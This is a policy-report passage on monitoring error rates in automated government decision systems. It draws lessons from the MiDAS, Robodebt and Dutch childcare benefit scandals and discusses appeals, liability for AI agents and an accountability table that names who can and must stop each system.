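Once an agency has decided what error rate would make it stop the system, it needs a regular check that can detect that rate.

Example

The agency expects 10% of its suspensions to be wrong. Each month it investigates 200 of them, chosen at random, which takes 100 hours at 30 minutes each. It expects to find about 20 errors and will stop new suspensions if it finds 30 or more. If the true rate is still 10%, chance alone will trigger a stop in only one or two months out of a hundred. If the rate has doubled to 20%, the check will trigger a stop in about 97 months out of a hundred.

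A lower trigger would detect smaller changes, but would also stop a sound system more often.

### Three failures of automated government

Three public scandals show what happens without these arrangements. Only one of them involved software that learned from data.

| | MiDAS, Michigan | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Rules that people had written | A formula for averaging income | A learning risk model, followed by decisions by officials |
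| What people faced | Fraud findings and penalties | Demands to repay benefits | Demands to repay a whole year's benefit or more |
| People affected | About 40,000 wrongly accused | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | Tens of thousands of families |
| Main period | 2013–2015 | 2015–2019 | 2005–2019 |

#### Michigan

MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' records. When the records differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if no answer arrived within ten days it could record a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using after they found work. The penalty could be four times the disputed sum, plus interest.

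The state stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015. It later reviewed more than 22,000 of them and found the 93% error rate described earlier. By 2017 it had refunded about $21 million, and it moved the agency's director to another post. Legislators reduced the penalties that year. People who had lost homes or gone bankrupt still had not been compensated for those losses. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

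OMB's rules would not have prevented this, because MiDAS was a state system that followed written rules. In 2024, commenters asked OMB to extend the practices to state programmes that receive federal money, and OMB replied that such funding was outside the memorandum's scope.

#### Australia

Robodebt took a person's yearly income from tax records and divided it evenly across the fortnights of the year. If that average was higher than the income the person had reported while on benefits, the system could raise a debt. A student who worked only in the summer would seem to have been earning all year. Officials used to check such differences with employers, but under Robodebt recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years before.

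Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might need new legislation. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, of which the government had collected about A$751 million. Refunds began in 2020, and in 2025 the government agreed to a further A$475 million in compensation.

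A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its July 2023 report. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials, including two heads of department, had breached the code of conduct 97 times. The national anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate, then opened an investigation of six people in 2025. The main reforms include a new Administrative Review Tribunal, which has been hearing cases since October 2024, and a council to watch for recurring problems in government decisions. The royal commission also recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, and the government began consulting on one in late 2024.

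#### The Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to give each application for childcare benefit a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. One risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found that the officials received no explanation for the high scores.

The model only selected people for checking. Much of the harm came afterwards, from officials and judges who read the law as requiring parents to repay everything for a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid share of the costs. The highest administrative court abandoned that reading in October 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parliament, ministers, officials and judges had all contributed to an "unprecedented injustice".

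The government resigned in January 2021, although the same prime minister led the next one. Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against the tax authority, but the data protection authority fined it €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Parents whom the government recognises as victims receive at least €30,000. Officials were still working through claims in 2025, eight years after the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's conduct. A 2020 law lets the tax authority make exceptions for people in hardship, and the government now runs a public register of its algorithms.

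In these cases, whether a system counts as AI does not reliably show how dangerous it is. OMB's definition would exclude the two systems that acted with the least human involvement, but it would include the Dutch model, where a person examined each case and the families still lost their money.

Each of the three governments also had early evidence of the fault, but none had a person with both a duty to act on that evidence and the power to stop the system.

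### Who appeals, and who does not

A low number of appeals does not prove that a system works, because people may not learn of a decision in time to appeal it. In Michigan, many people first learned of a fraud finding when the state took their wages or tax refund, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

In Australia, some people appealed and won, but a successful appeal corrected only that person's debt and left the formula for calculating debts in place. A tribunal member ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed the ruling nor changed the scheme, and other recipients could not use the ruling because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

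In 2023, members of private Medicare plans in the United States appealed only about 12% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. The insurers fully or partly overturned more than 80% of the refusals they reconsidered. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the refusals that were not appealed were not necessarily wrong at the same rate, but it would be surprising if nearly all of them were right.

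Example

In one month the payment-hold agency suspends 11,160 payments, 900 of them to honest claimants. Of those 900 claimants, 45 appeal and 36 win. A manager who counts only successful appeals will report an error rate of 0.3%, when the true rate is 8%.

People who don't appeal may be ill, may not read English well, or may assume they did something wrong. The agency's monthly random sample should therefore include suspensions that nobody has challenged. The agency could also compare appeal rates between districts and languages. If Spanish speakers appeal half as often as everyone else, the letter may be the reason.

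### Liability for AI agents

Most of the current legal argument about AI agents concerns companies, but agencies that buy agents will feel its effects.

The main American approaches do not treat the AI agent as the wrongdoer. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises a Stanford paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that a court can attribute an agent's conduct to people or companies without treating the agent as a legal person. Courts already do something similar when they attribute an employee's knowledge to a corporation.

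Existing law offers several ways to assign responsibility. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* discusses agency law, under which an organisation may be bound by actions it authorised, appeared to authorise, or knowingly benefited from afterwards. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court let discrimination claims proceed against the vendor of a tool for screening job applicants, and the employers could also be liable. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that a former Federal Trade Commission official expected courts to examine the company's conduct rather than the model.

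These routes work less well when several agents act together. Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, describes one company's agent handing work to a second company's agent, which calls on a third, in a combination no person chose. AB 316 stops the companies from blaming the AI but does not settle which of them must pay. Srinivasan wants legislators to require records of interactions between agents. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

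Contracts may move the cost to the customer. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Observer points out that even if a vendor promises to reimburse the customer, the promise probably has a cap and does not prevent a lawsuit. Dickinson Wright also describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026. It could make both builders and business users of agents civilly and criminally liable when an agent hacks something.

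A claimant who wants damages from a federal agency faces older obstacles. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims for negligence by federal employees, but it generally does not cover contractors, and it excludes policy choices, which a court might take to include the decision to buy a fraud detector. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to let people who had wrongly lost their disability benefits sue officials personally for damages, even though back payments could not make up for all the harm. For most claimants, the agency's own process for correcting errors will therefore matter more than liability law.

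Artzt and deVadoss argue that an organisation's decision to let an agent act without prior review should create legal duties, and that the parties should explicitly divide responsibility beforehand.

### An accountability record for each example

An agency could put that division of responsibility on a single page and attach it to the signed impact assessment. The entries below are suggestions for the two invented systems.

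| | Payment hold | Valve |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the risk | Head of the benefits programme | Head of the agency's water division |
| Sets the limits | The same official: 100 suspensions a day, five working days each | The same official; the plant manager may only tighten them |
| Vendor's duties | Disclose known faults; announce every model change beforehand | The same, and supply spare sensors |
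| Monitors | Fraud-system manager, with a monthly sample of 200 suspensions | Operator on shift, with regular tests of the reserve tank |
| Can stop the AI | The manager or the deputy on duty, without asking anyone | The operator, who switches to the simple chemical probe |
| Must stop the AI | After 30 errors in a monthly sample | After two false closures in a month or a failed test |
| Log | Data, score, model version, orders and human decisions | Sensor readings, valve position, tank level and operator's actions |
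| Notice | Claimant, by letter and text message on the first day | Hospital and fire service at once; residents the same day |
| Deadline for review | Two working days if the claimant needs the money for food or rent; otherwise five | Inspection within 30 minutes; water back on before the tank runs out |
| Can reverse the action | A reviewer outside the fraud team | The operator |
| Investigates serious errors | The inspector general | An engineer from outside the plant |
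| Pays and corrects | The agency: back payment, corrected records, a search for similar cases | The agency: repairs, compensation where the law allows, new limits |

The last row may require action by Congress. Federal agencies can spend money only for purposes the law permits, so the benefits agency may be able to restore a payment but not cover the late fee that a landlord charged in the meantime. The agency should find out whether it has the authority to cover such losses before the first suspension, and ask for it if it doesn't.

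The agency should also test the entries. At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, a colleague can call the number for stopping the system and note how long it takes to reach someone who can do so. When an official leaves, the successor should read the latest error figures and then sign for the risk. Otherwise the system runs on the authority of someone who no longer works there.
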